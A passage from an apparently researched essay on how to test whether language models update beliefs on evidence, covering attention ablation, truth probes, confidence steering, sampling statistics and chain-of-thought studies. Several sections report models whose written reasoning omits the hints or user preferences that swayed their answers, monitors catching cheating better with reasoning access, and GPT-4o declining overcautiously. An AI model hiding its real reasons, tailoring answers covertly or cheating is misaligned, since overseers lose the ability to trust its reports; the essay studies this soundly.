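People in this game made larger errors of inference than the reasoning models did, yet they were clearly using the evidence. Human judgment departs from Bayes' rule in other ways too. In 1992, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found that people's confidence depends more on how extreme the evidence is than on how much of it there is. A difference between a model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones is therefore not enough to show that the model follows cues. For apes, a tester can't calculate the size of the departure from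 Bayes' rule without knowing how strong a rattle is as evidence.

A test of updating should check whether the response changes with the strength of the evidence. The table shows how four subjects that start with a belief of 0.5 would respond to evidence of different strengths. The cautious subject updates as if the likelihood ratio were its square root, and the excitable subject updates as if it were its square.

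| Subject | 1:1 | 3:1 | 9:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Excitable | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Cue-follower | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If we test only with the 3:1 evidence, the cue-follower seems to update perfectly, while the cautious and excitable subjects both seem irrational. If we test with all three strengths, we see that the cautious and excitable subjects' beliefs move further when the evidence is stronger and don't change when it is worthless.

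Real subjects can combine these patterns. In Kumaran's experiments, for example, Gemma 3 12B responded to opposing advice as the excitable subject would, but often followed worthless advice as the cue-follower would. The open models in the coin experiments used the proportion of heads but weighted the evidence differently depending on its form. Li and colleagues didn't test people, so it isn't known whether people shown the same records and summaries would weigh them more equally.

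## Tracing whether the answer depends on the evidence

A model can change its belief by the right amount for the wrong reason. In the parcel problem, a model that picks the depot next to the higher percentage makes the same choices as one that weighs the two scanners' reports. Testers can try to tell such models apart by changing the prompt, but they can also look for the cause of an answer more directly. They can rerun the same model with one piece of evidence missing, read its internal activity, and change that activity. Little of this is possible with an ape, because it remembers the first trial and would need surgery before anyone could record or alter the activity of its brain cells.

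### Hiding one paragraph

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the first method on stories about what people think other people think. Suppose Amy and Ben both see a cake go into the fridge. Ben leaves, and Amy moves the cake to the cupboard. The answer to "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" is the fridge, and the deciding paragraph is the one in which they both saw it go in. The paragraph about the cupboard answers the simpler question of where Amy thinks the cake is. The study's hardest questions involve chains of five such beliefs.

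The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, which answered only 33.2% and 25.3% of the questions correctly. They then blocked attention from the question and the answer to parts of the story, so that the model couldn't look back at those parts when it answered. They measured the drop in the probability of its original answer in nats, which are units of natural log probability. A drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.72, so a probability of 0.90 falls to 0.33.

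| Original answer | Hidden text | Drop for Gemma (nats) | Drop for Qwen3 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The deciding paragraph | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| Correct | All paragraphs that answer simpler questions | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Correct | The same number of random paragraphs | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Right only for a simpler question | The paragraph that answers the simpler question | 12.6 | 11.2 |
| Right only for a simpler question | The deciding paragraph | 0.01 | 0.13 |

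A drop of 16.7 nats divides a probability by about 18 million, and a drop of 12.1 nats divides it by about 180,000. Hiding random paragraphs lowered the probability by only 6% and 2%, so these drops didn't come merely from blocking attention.

The last two rows cover wrong answers like "the cupboard" in the cake example. These answers depended heavily on the paragraph of the story that answers the simpler question, which had the largest effect of any paragraph in 81% of these cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen3. In most of these cases, then, the models used evidence that answered a different question rather than guessing or ignoring the evidence, and an accuracy score would not reveal this.

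The method can also reveal correct answers that depend less on the evidence. When the models chose from seven options instead of answering freely, hiding the deciding paragraph caused a drop of 9.0 nats for Gemma and only 4.0 for Qwen3. For the deepest questions, Qwen3's drop was only about 1 nat. You et al. suggest that the models reached some of these answers by elimination. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy rose from 34.0% to 92.4% when it had options, but outside researchers can't block attention in a closed model to find out why.

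However, the deciding paragraph contains the word "fridge" as well as the evidence about Ben. A model that habitually copies the place from a certain kind of sentence could show the same drop when that sentence is removed. The parcel problem has the same weakness. Both a Bayesian and a model that follows the higher percentage switch to depot B if the tester hides the report from North (90% accurate), and both stay with A if the tester hides the report from South (75% accurate). The answer can therefore depend on the right sentence even if the model treats that sentence only as a cue. To tell the two models apart, the tester has to keep the sentence and change what it shows, for instance by using alarms whose false-alarm rates make the highest percentage the weaker evidence.

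A small drop is also ambiguous. Two paragraphs may support the same answer, so hiding either one changes little. Or later text may carry information from the hidden paragraph. This could have happened when Park and colleagues blocked attention after a retraction. Deleting the paragraph before the model reads the story prevents this, but the rest of the story may then make less sense.

### Reading a belief from internal activity

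A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's internal activity. It doesn't see the sentence itself. A probe that works might let a tester follow what a model takes to be true without relying on its answers, but it may have learned to detect something other than truth. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief:

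- **Accuracy:** what the probe reads should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the truth.
- **Coherence:** the readings should fit together. A model that strongly believes "Paris is in France" should strongly disbelieve "Paris is not in France", and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the reading.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading beliefs should work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
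- **Use:** the model should rely on the representation when it produces its output.

Each standard is a matter of degree, and accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a representation meets it. Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had trained on sentences without negations. The probes were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but 40% to 60% accurate when the set included sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". A probe that other researchers had selected for coherence also failed on negations. Many properties besides truth are coherent, such as being believed by most Westerners.

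Decoding information from a model also doesn't show that the model uses it, because the information may have no effect on its answer. Agolli distinguishes the information a system contains from the information it uses and the information available to its self-assessment. He cites a 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues in which a probe separated one model's correct answers from its errors with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. Orgad and colleagues also report that a model may encode the correct answer and still consistently give a wrong one. In that case, a tester who relied on the probe would conclude that the model had updated, even though the update had no effect on its answer.

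The probe may compute part of the answer itself. Suppose the model's activity encodes the two scanners' accuracies separately, and researchers train a probe on many parcel problems to predict the correct depot. The probe could learn to compare the accuracies even if the model never does. To avoid this, the researchers could train the probe on plain statements about where parcels are, then apply it unchanged to problems with conflicting reports.

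The four standards apply to beliefs at a single time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change as it reads new information, which matters most for a test of updating. A natural extension would require the probe's reading to follow the strength of the evidence. In the parcel problem, the probe's probability for depot A should fall from 0.75 to 0.25 when the tester swaps the accuracies, and shouldn't change when the tester adds a sentence about the weather.

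### Changing the activity

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and seeing whether the output changes as a change of belief would predict. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model choosing an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then chooses the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

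Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, ran an experiment of this kind on confidence. They gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time. Its confidence in the first round, calculated from its token probabilities, was a much better predictor of when it would decline than the question's difficulty was. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

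To test whether low confidence caused the model to decline to answer, rather than just correlating with it, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They took 50 questions it had answered correctly, 25 confidently and 25 less confidently. They calculated the average difference in activity between the two sets, then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. Without intervention, Gemma declined 28.2% of the time. This rose to 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

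The pattern may include a preference for answering over declining as well as confidence, because the researchers chose the two sets of questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining. Such a preference would change how often the model declines even if it felt no surer of any answer. A further analysis attributes 67.1% of the effect to shifts in confidence, but it measures those shifts by nearly the same gap, and that gap largely determines whether the model declines. Deriving the pattern from the first round, when the model couldn't decline, would be more convincing. Researchers could then check whether the pattern also affects other behaviour that should depend on confidence, such as how readily the model accepts advice.

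Kumaran and colleagues also told models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it was overcautious. When it was 80% confident, it declined half the time even at a threshold of about 46%. Changing the threshold changes how often the model declines without giving it any evidence about the question, so a tester who saw only whether it declined could wrongly conclude that its beliefs had changed.

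Even a perfect intervention on confidence would show only that confidence affects the answer, not that evidence normally sets the confidence. Researchers can steer a model's belief about a coin without any evidence. To test the whole path in the parcel problem, a tester could run the model on a second prompt with the accuracies swapped, then copy the activity that represents them into the original run. This should change the answer from A to B. A model that follows the higher percentage would also switch, so the tester would still need the problem with the alarms.

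### Written reasoning as testimony

Reading a model's chain of thought is much easier than tracing whether its answer depends on the evidence, but a tester should not assume the chain of thought is accurate. It may omit or misstate what influenced the answer.

The usual test is to add a hint to a question and examine the cases in which the model changes its answer to match the hint. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only about a quarter of these cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) puts the figure for DeepSeek R1 in the same experiment at 39%.

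Such figures depend on how researchers decide whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. In the new experiments in *Lie to Me*, one automated judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while the figure was 82.6% with a different automated method. The figures also depend on which text researchers read. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a study by Yüksel and colleagues in which twelve reasoning models acknowledged an influential hint 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their answers.

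The source of the cue matters too. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, by giving them information about a user's preferences, such as political views. This information came either in the user's message or from a tool that retrieved, for example, the user's emails. Some versions stated the preference, and others left the model to infer it. When an answer matched the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer.

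All 15 models stated this decision less often when the same text came from a tool instead of the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap.

Many of these answers could have matched the user's preference by coincidence, since each question had two sides and between 43% and 58% of the answers took the preferred one. Where that happened, the model would have had no influence to report in its reasoning. Coincidences could explain the gap between message and tool only if they were more common with the tool. Gema and colleagues presented each question with both preferences, so a tester could avoid the problem by counting only the cases where the answer changed sides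 along with the preference.

Jeripity Venkata instead examined how a model's reasoning changes when its answer changes. Eight models answered factual questions after seeing a document that contradicted the correct answer. One prompt presented the document as a source the user had found, and another told the model to answer from its own knowledge. In 71 cases, the same model gave opposite answers to the two prompts. Its reasoning for the two answers was nearly as similar (0.784 on a scale of textual similarity) as reasoning that led to the same answer (0.817). In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the same three facts about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki under both prompts, but accepted the document's claim that he was a politician under only one of them.

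This is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it may seem, because Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts. The prompts differed mainly in which source the model should trust, so those phrases may have contained the real reason for the change.

A model's stated reasoning can also misrepresent how it reached its answer when nobody has planted a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) reports that models asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X sometimes argue plausibly for "yes" both times. At least one of those arguments must be wrong, and a bias towards "yes" may have produced both answers. The rate was as high as 13% for some models, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

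### Reasoning after the decision

A model's answer may be set before it finishes reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from their activity partway through the reasoning. They compared the probes with a monitor, another language model that read the same unfinished text. On questions that mostly required recall, the probes could often predict the answer from the beginning, well before the monitor could find it in the text. On hard science questions, the probes and the monitor improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1. Their rates of improvement differed by 0.012, compared with 0.417 on the recall questions. For GPT-OSS, the rates differed by 0.227 on the science questions and 0.435 on the recall questions.

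The researchers also interrupted the reasoning and made the model answer immediately. The results were similar, so the model could use the information the probes had found. On easy questions, the text may still give good reasons for the answer, but it isn't a record of how the model arrived at it. Passages where a model backtracked or reconsidered appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed large changes in belief. However, Boppana and colleagues didn't consistently find that these passages and the changes in belief occurred at the same point.

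A cue that suggests an answer can have a similar effect. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B answered 100 questions with and without such a cue. With the cue, it switched to the suggested answer on 58 questions, gave that answer both times on 37, and gave a different answer on five. Far fewer steps in its reasoning affected the answer when it had the cue. On the five questions where it didn't follow the cue, about as many steps affected the answer as without the cue, though five cases are too few to conclude much.

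*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes these possibilities as two routes by which information in the prompt can reach the answer, either through the written reasoning or directly. If the answer stays the same when a tester changes the reasoning, the direct route was probably enough to produce it. But an answer that depends entirely on the reasoning can still be a response to a cue. A model might write "90 is higher than 75, so the parcel is in A" and answer A without understanding what the percentages mean.

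Written reasoning can still be useful. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research in which a monitor given only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, while one also given its reasoning caught 95%. In the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, the confidence that models expressed in words helped predict when they would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. But models have limited access to their own states. Agolli cites a 2025 study in which Jack Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activity and asked the model about it. The most capable models succeeded on only about 20% of trials under the best conditions.

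A tester can check a stated reason by changing the facts it refers to. Suppose a model writes that it chose A because North is the more accurate scanner. The tester swaps the accuracies and runs the prompt again in a new conversation. If the model still chooses A, perhaps now explaining that North reported first, its first reason probably didn't decide its answer. If it switches to B, the answer did depend on the accuracies, and the tester can use the alarms to find out whether the model weighs the accuracies as evidence or just follows the higher number.

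## Judging a pass or a failure

A model may pass a test by following a rule that the controls didn't exclude, or fail because of something in the test unrelated to weighing evidence. Several researchers who draw on animal and infant research have written guides on how to avoid misreading either result.

### Three guides and a test of GPT-4o

In *Position*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues propose five principles:

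- Design control conditions as if trying to refute your own explanation.
- Vary the materials, in case the result depends on one set of them.
- Look at what kinds of mistake the subject makes as well as how many.
- Keep claims about behaviour apart from claims about the mechanism behind it.
- Give the subject a fair chance, allowing for what it can perceive and do.

The six principles in Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* overlap heavily with these. She adds that testers should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in nonhumans (people take a monkey's smile for happiness when it signals terror) and should publish negative results. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, organise their advice around two errors, crediting a system with an ability it lacks and missing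 one it has.

The guides differ mainly in what a tester should assume before seeing the evidence. Rane and colleagues start from the simplest explanation of a success, while Voudouris and colleagues want testers to rule out alternative explanations before concluding that an ability is present or absent. Rane and colleagues also let a tester report a "functional" ability without specifying the mechanism, whereas Mitchell urges testers to investigate it.

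Rane and colleagues applied their principles to transitive inference, such as inferring from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" that "A is bigger than C". They gave GPT-4o the six neighbouring pairs from a chain of seven items and asked about all pairs. In a final version, they removed the words for size. GPT-4o chose between the two words in each neighbouring pair ten times, and they told it only whether each choice was correct. It then had to choose between words that it hadn't seen together.

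| Material | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animal names in their true order of size | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | 92% |
| Animal names in the reverse of their true order | 78% |
| Words with feedback only | 40%, about chance |

The highest score is the least informative, because a model that ignored the prompt and relied on what it had learned about animals in training would also get every pair in the first row right. That model would get every pair in the third row wrong, so the 78% there shows that GPT-4o mostly followed the prompt even when the prompt contradicted its training.

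Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no general ability to make transitive inferences. The last row is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because correct and incorrect choices don't have to form a ranking. For example, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock doesn't beat paper. A model that learned the six pairs and guessed on the rest made no logical mistake. The tester could check whether the model failed for this reason by telling it that the words form a single ranking.

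Some animals choose correctly after feedback alone, but researchers disagree about whether these animals reason. Allen (2006) notes that associative explanations fit the usual five-item laboratory task, but that it's unclear how well they extend to primate hierarchies, which may have scores of members.

### Which explanation of a pass is simpler?

Rane and colleagues take their preference for simple explanations from Morgan's canon, a rule the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s. It forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. An ape that picks the rattling cup may just like the sound, so under the canon a tester shouldn't credit it with causal reasoning until a control rules this out.

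Many researchers read "lower" as "simpler", but Halina (2026), in *Morgan's Canon*, reports that critics consider this version an unreliable guide to the truth. According to *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, it may even be the opposite of what Morgan intended, since he expected people to object that his rule would make them miss the simplest explanation. Morgan's rule can have this effect in the chimpanzee experiments, where a single capacity to weigh evidence is a simpler explanation than the combination of "lower" rules needed to replace it.

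The simpler explanation is even harder to identify when the subject is a language model. Remembering ten thousand answers seems to require less intelligence than learning one general rule, but the rule takes much less information to store. A model is also trained on so much text that a critic can attribute almost any correct answer to a similar passage. That explanation can't be tested unless the critic also says which problems the model should get wrong.

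Knowing how a model was trained doesn't help either. Grzankowski and colleagues note that training to predict the next token is consistent with both superficial pattern matching and a general ability to reason about minds. Hussain, Mata and Wulff likewise argue in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (2025) that people who call models "just next-token predictors" need to justify the claim that models are nothing more than that.

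*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) questions whether explaining a model's behavior by a lower process, such as association, rules out thinking. It argues that if models have mental states, the transitions between those states are probably associative, because reasons can't change the transitions directly. Only the equivalent of conditioning can change them, either by presenting a cue without its usual outcome or by pairing it with a different one. But people's associations count as thinking, as when "unscrupulous" brings "lawyer" to mind, so perhaps a model's should too.

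In a test of belief revision, a note withdraws the grounds for an answer, which gives the model a reason to change it. A model that handles such notes correctly therefore seems to respond to reasons. Someone who holds the associative view could reply that the note changes only the model's input, not its learned transitions.

*Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealisation* suggests a more modest role for simplicity, helping researchers think of hypotheses but not choose between them. The tester would then choose by running the cases where the hypotheses predict different answers.

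### How controls changed the infant helper result

The dispute over whether infants prefer helpers shows how much controls can change the interpretation of a result. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom had already ruled out a preference for upward movement in their 2007 study. When they replaced the climber with a block that had no eyes and never moved by itself, infants were as likely to choose the puppet that pushed it down the hill as the one that pushed it up.

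Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, found that infants' choices followed the climber's bounce rather than whether a puppet helped or hindered him. Twelve of 16 infants chose the helper when the climber bounced only in the helping scenes, and 12 of 16 chose the hinderer when he bounced only in the hindering scenes. When he bounced in both, eight infants chose each puppet.

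Scarf and colleagues' explanation was simpler, but they accepted that it still needed evidence. They followed guidelines by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who had argued that anyone who explains infants' behaviour by simpler processes must provide evidence for those processes too.

But their puppet's eyes also differed from the original's. In the 2007 study, the climber's pupils were fixed so that he looked uphill. In the new videos, the pupils were loose and often pointed downhill, so infants might not have realised that he wanted to reach the top. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested this by varying the climber's gaze and the bounce.

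| Videos | Climber looks uphill | Climber bounces at the top | Infants who chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | 20 of 24 |
| New | Yes | No | 19 of 25 |
| New | No | Yes | 12 of 25 |
| Scarf's | No | Yes | 9 of 24 |

Infants preferred the helper when the climber looked uphill, whether or not he bounced, and the bounce alone had no clear effect. However, only 9 of 24 infants chose the helper after watching Scarf's videos, compared with 12 of 16 in Scarf's study. Hamlin therefore hadn't reproduced the result she was trying to explain.

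*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, reports no significant preference for the helper across 37 laboratories. The bounce and the gaze may therefore be competing explanations of an effect that is much weaker than it first seemed, or absent. Such mistakes are easy to make with small groups. If 16 infants choose at random, 12 or more will pick the helper about 4% of the time. Someone testing a language model can check in an afternoon whether the basic result holds on new prompts, and should do so before designing controls to explain it.

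### Failures that don't show a missing ability

The dogs seemed unable to track a hidden reward because the container that carried it distracted them. According to Voudouris and colleagues, several other kinds of task now suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects. The dogs had this competence, but the distraction impaired their performance.

Tokenisation can have a similar effect on a language model. If a model receives 1234567 as "123", "456" and "7", the groups of digits may not line up with those of the number it has to add. Grouping from the right ("1", "234", "567") lines them up by place value, and Voudouris and colleagues cite evidence that this greatly improves arithmetic. A tester who puts long numbers in the parcel problem may therefore measure arithmetic instead of belief revision.

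The form of the question can also affect whether a model passes. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models' grammar in two ways. They asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences. Models often did better when tested by probabilities. The question required explicit judgments about grammar, and a speaker can use grammar correctly without being able to make such judgments.

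Millière and Rathkopf call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a failure always shows a missing ability. Besides task demands, they describe two other causes of misleading failures. The first is too little computation. An experimental model had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars for glow sticks. It favoured "jars" after a few internal steps and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Park's results for Qwen3 14B may be another example, since it kept far more of its correct answers when it reasoned in writing first. The second cause is interference, as when a network has learned a general method for a kind of addition but memorised answers still disrupt it.

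Comparisons with people can also be unfair. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf identify a second bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it uses a different method from people. A model that adds by an unfamiliar but general method can still add, while one that looks up memorised sums cannot. Similarly, a model that writes down the number of heads and tails before estimating a probability may be updating properly, even if people would estimate it intuitively.

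If a tester can blame every failure on the wording, the tokens or too little time, no result could show that a model doesn't update on evidence. Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions for blaming a failure on an extra demand of the task. The demand must reduce performance, and it must be conceptually independent of the ability being tested.

The second condition is hard to apply to belief revision. Suppose a model keeps trusting North's report after reading that North's sensor had no power. The failure is excusable if the model understood that the report was worthless but miscalculated the new odds, and probably also if it forgot which scanner made the report. But if it remembered everything and didn't connect the lack of power with the report, it failed at what the test measures. The tester can distinguish these cases by asking the model, in separate conversations, to combine two stated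 odds, to name the scanner that reported A, and to say whether a report from a scanner without power is informative.

An excuse for a failure should also lead to a new prediction. Hamlin predicted that fixing the climber's gaze would restore the preference even without the bounce. A tester who blames the wording for a model's failure should likewise rewrite the prompt and see whether the score rises. It should rise both on items where the model should change its answer and on items where it should keep it, because a rewrite that just makes the model more willing to switch would raise the score only on items that call for a change.

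### One model is one subject

Call tested 30 apes. If he had tested one ape 1,000 times, he would have learned a lot about that ape and little about apes in general. Sampling a language model repeatedly is like testing one ape repeatedly and erasing its memory after each trial. Every conversation uses the same weights, so 1,000 conversations still involve only one subject. If the tester turns off random sampling, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, and we learn little more from 1,000 samples than from one.

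Suppose a model gets the parcel problem right in 900 of 1,000 samples from a single prompt. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 88% to 92%, which looks very precise. Now suppose the tester writes ten wordings of the same problem and takes 100 samples of each. The model gets these percentages right:

90, 35, 80, 20, 95, 40, 60, 15, 85, 30

The average is 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the tester treats the 1,000 samples as independent, the interval is 52% to 58%, and the model appears to beat chance. Treating the ten wordings as the sample widens the interval to 33% to 77%, which is consistent with guessing. More samples of the first wording would not have shown that it happened to suit the model.

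The standard error, which measures how far the average is likely to be from the true value, has two parts:

standard error = √(B/k + W/(k × n))

k is the number of wordings, and n is the number of samples of each. B is the variance in accuracy between wordings, and W is the average variance between samples of one wording. In this example, B is about 0.09 and W is about 0.16. Each row in the table uses 1,000 samples.

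| Wordings | Samples of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 30 percentage points |
| 10 | 100 | 10 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 points |

Increasing n reduces only the second part, so the tester should add more wordings instead, and these need to differ in more than a few words. A thousand versions of the parcel problem cover only parcel problems, so a claim about updating on evidence in general needs other stories and formats. Ivanova (2024) points out in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* that success on 20 varied reasoning tasks is much better evidence of reasoning than success on one.

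For a claim about language models in general, each model tested is one data point. These data points aren't fully independent, because models from one developer often share training data and methods. At least six of the ten models that Park and colleagues tested belong to two families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The average over the ten also describes the individual models poorly, since some almost always kept an answer that should stay the same and others almost never did.

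A model's name may not identify which version was tested. Companies can update a model without changing its name, or withdraw it, so Ivanova recommends reporting the date of the test. She also suggests using open models for basic research, because other researchers can run exactly the same model later, and using closed models mainly for practical questions about those products.

Testers can easily try many wordings on a language model and then choose one that makes it look capable. If a model lacks the ability being tested and each wording still has a 5% chance of producing a significant result, a tester who tries 20 independent wordings has a 64% chance of finding at least one. Preregistration guards against this by having the tester publish the model version, how prompts will be generated, the number of samples and the analysis before running the test. A tester could still secretly run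 everything first and register only what worked, so it helps to have a program generate the final prompts after registration. Mitchell also wants researchers to publish the tests that found nothing, because readers otherwise can't tell how many attempts preceded a success.

### What the errors show

Models with the same score may be following different rules. Suppose three models each answer four versions of the parcel problem 100 times, and each gets 70% right overall.

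| Version | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North is more accurate and reports first | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| North is more accurate and reports last | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| South is more accurate and reports first | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| South is more accurate and reports last | 100 | 40 | 70 |

These results would arise if all three models weighed the scanners' accuracies 40% of the time. The rest of the time, Model 1 would follow the newest report, Model 2 would trust North, and Model 3 would guess. Model 3 might instead always weigh the accuracies but make mistakes on 30% of its answers. If such mistakes are less common when the evidence is lopsided, a tester could distinguish the two explanations for Model 3 by making one scanner far more accurate than the other.

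The errors in the GPT-4o experiment also give evidence of how the model reached its answers. Its accuracy was higher for items that were further apart in the list, as it is in people, pigeons and macaques. Working through the chain one link at a time should have produced the opposite pattern, because items further apart require more steps. This suggests that the model compared rough positions in the list, though similar errors don't prove that a model and an animal use the same process.

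Errors can also reveal the influence of training. Mitchell describes research in which GPT-4 made more mistakes on otherwise equivalent tasks when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text. A tester could check whether a model fails to update its beliefs mainly when the evidence points to an unusual conclusion. Such a failure may be partly justified, because an unusual conclusion often has a lower prior probability. The tester could control for this by stating in the prompt that the usual and unusual conclusions have the same prior probability, then measuring how much of the difference in updating remains.
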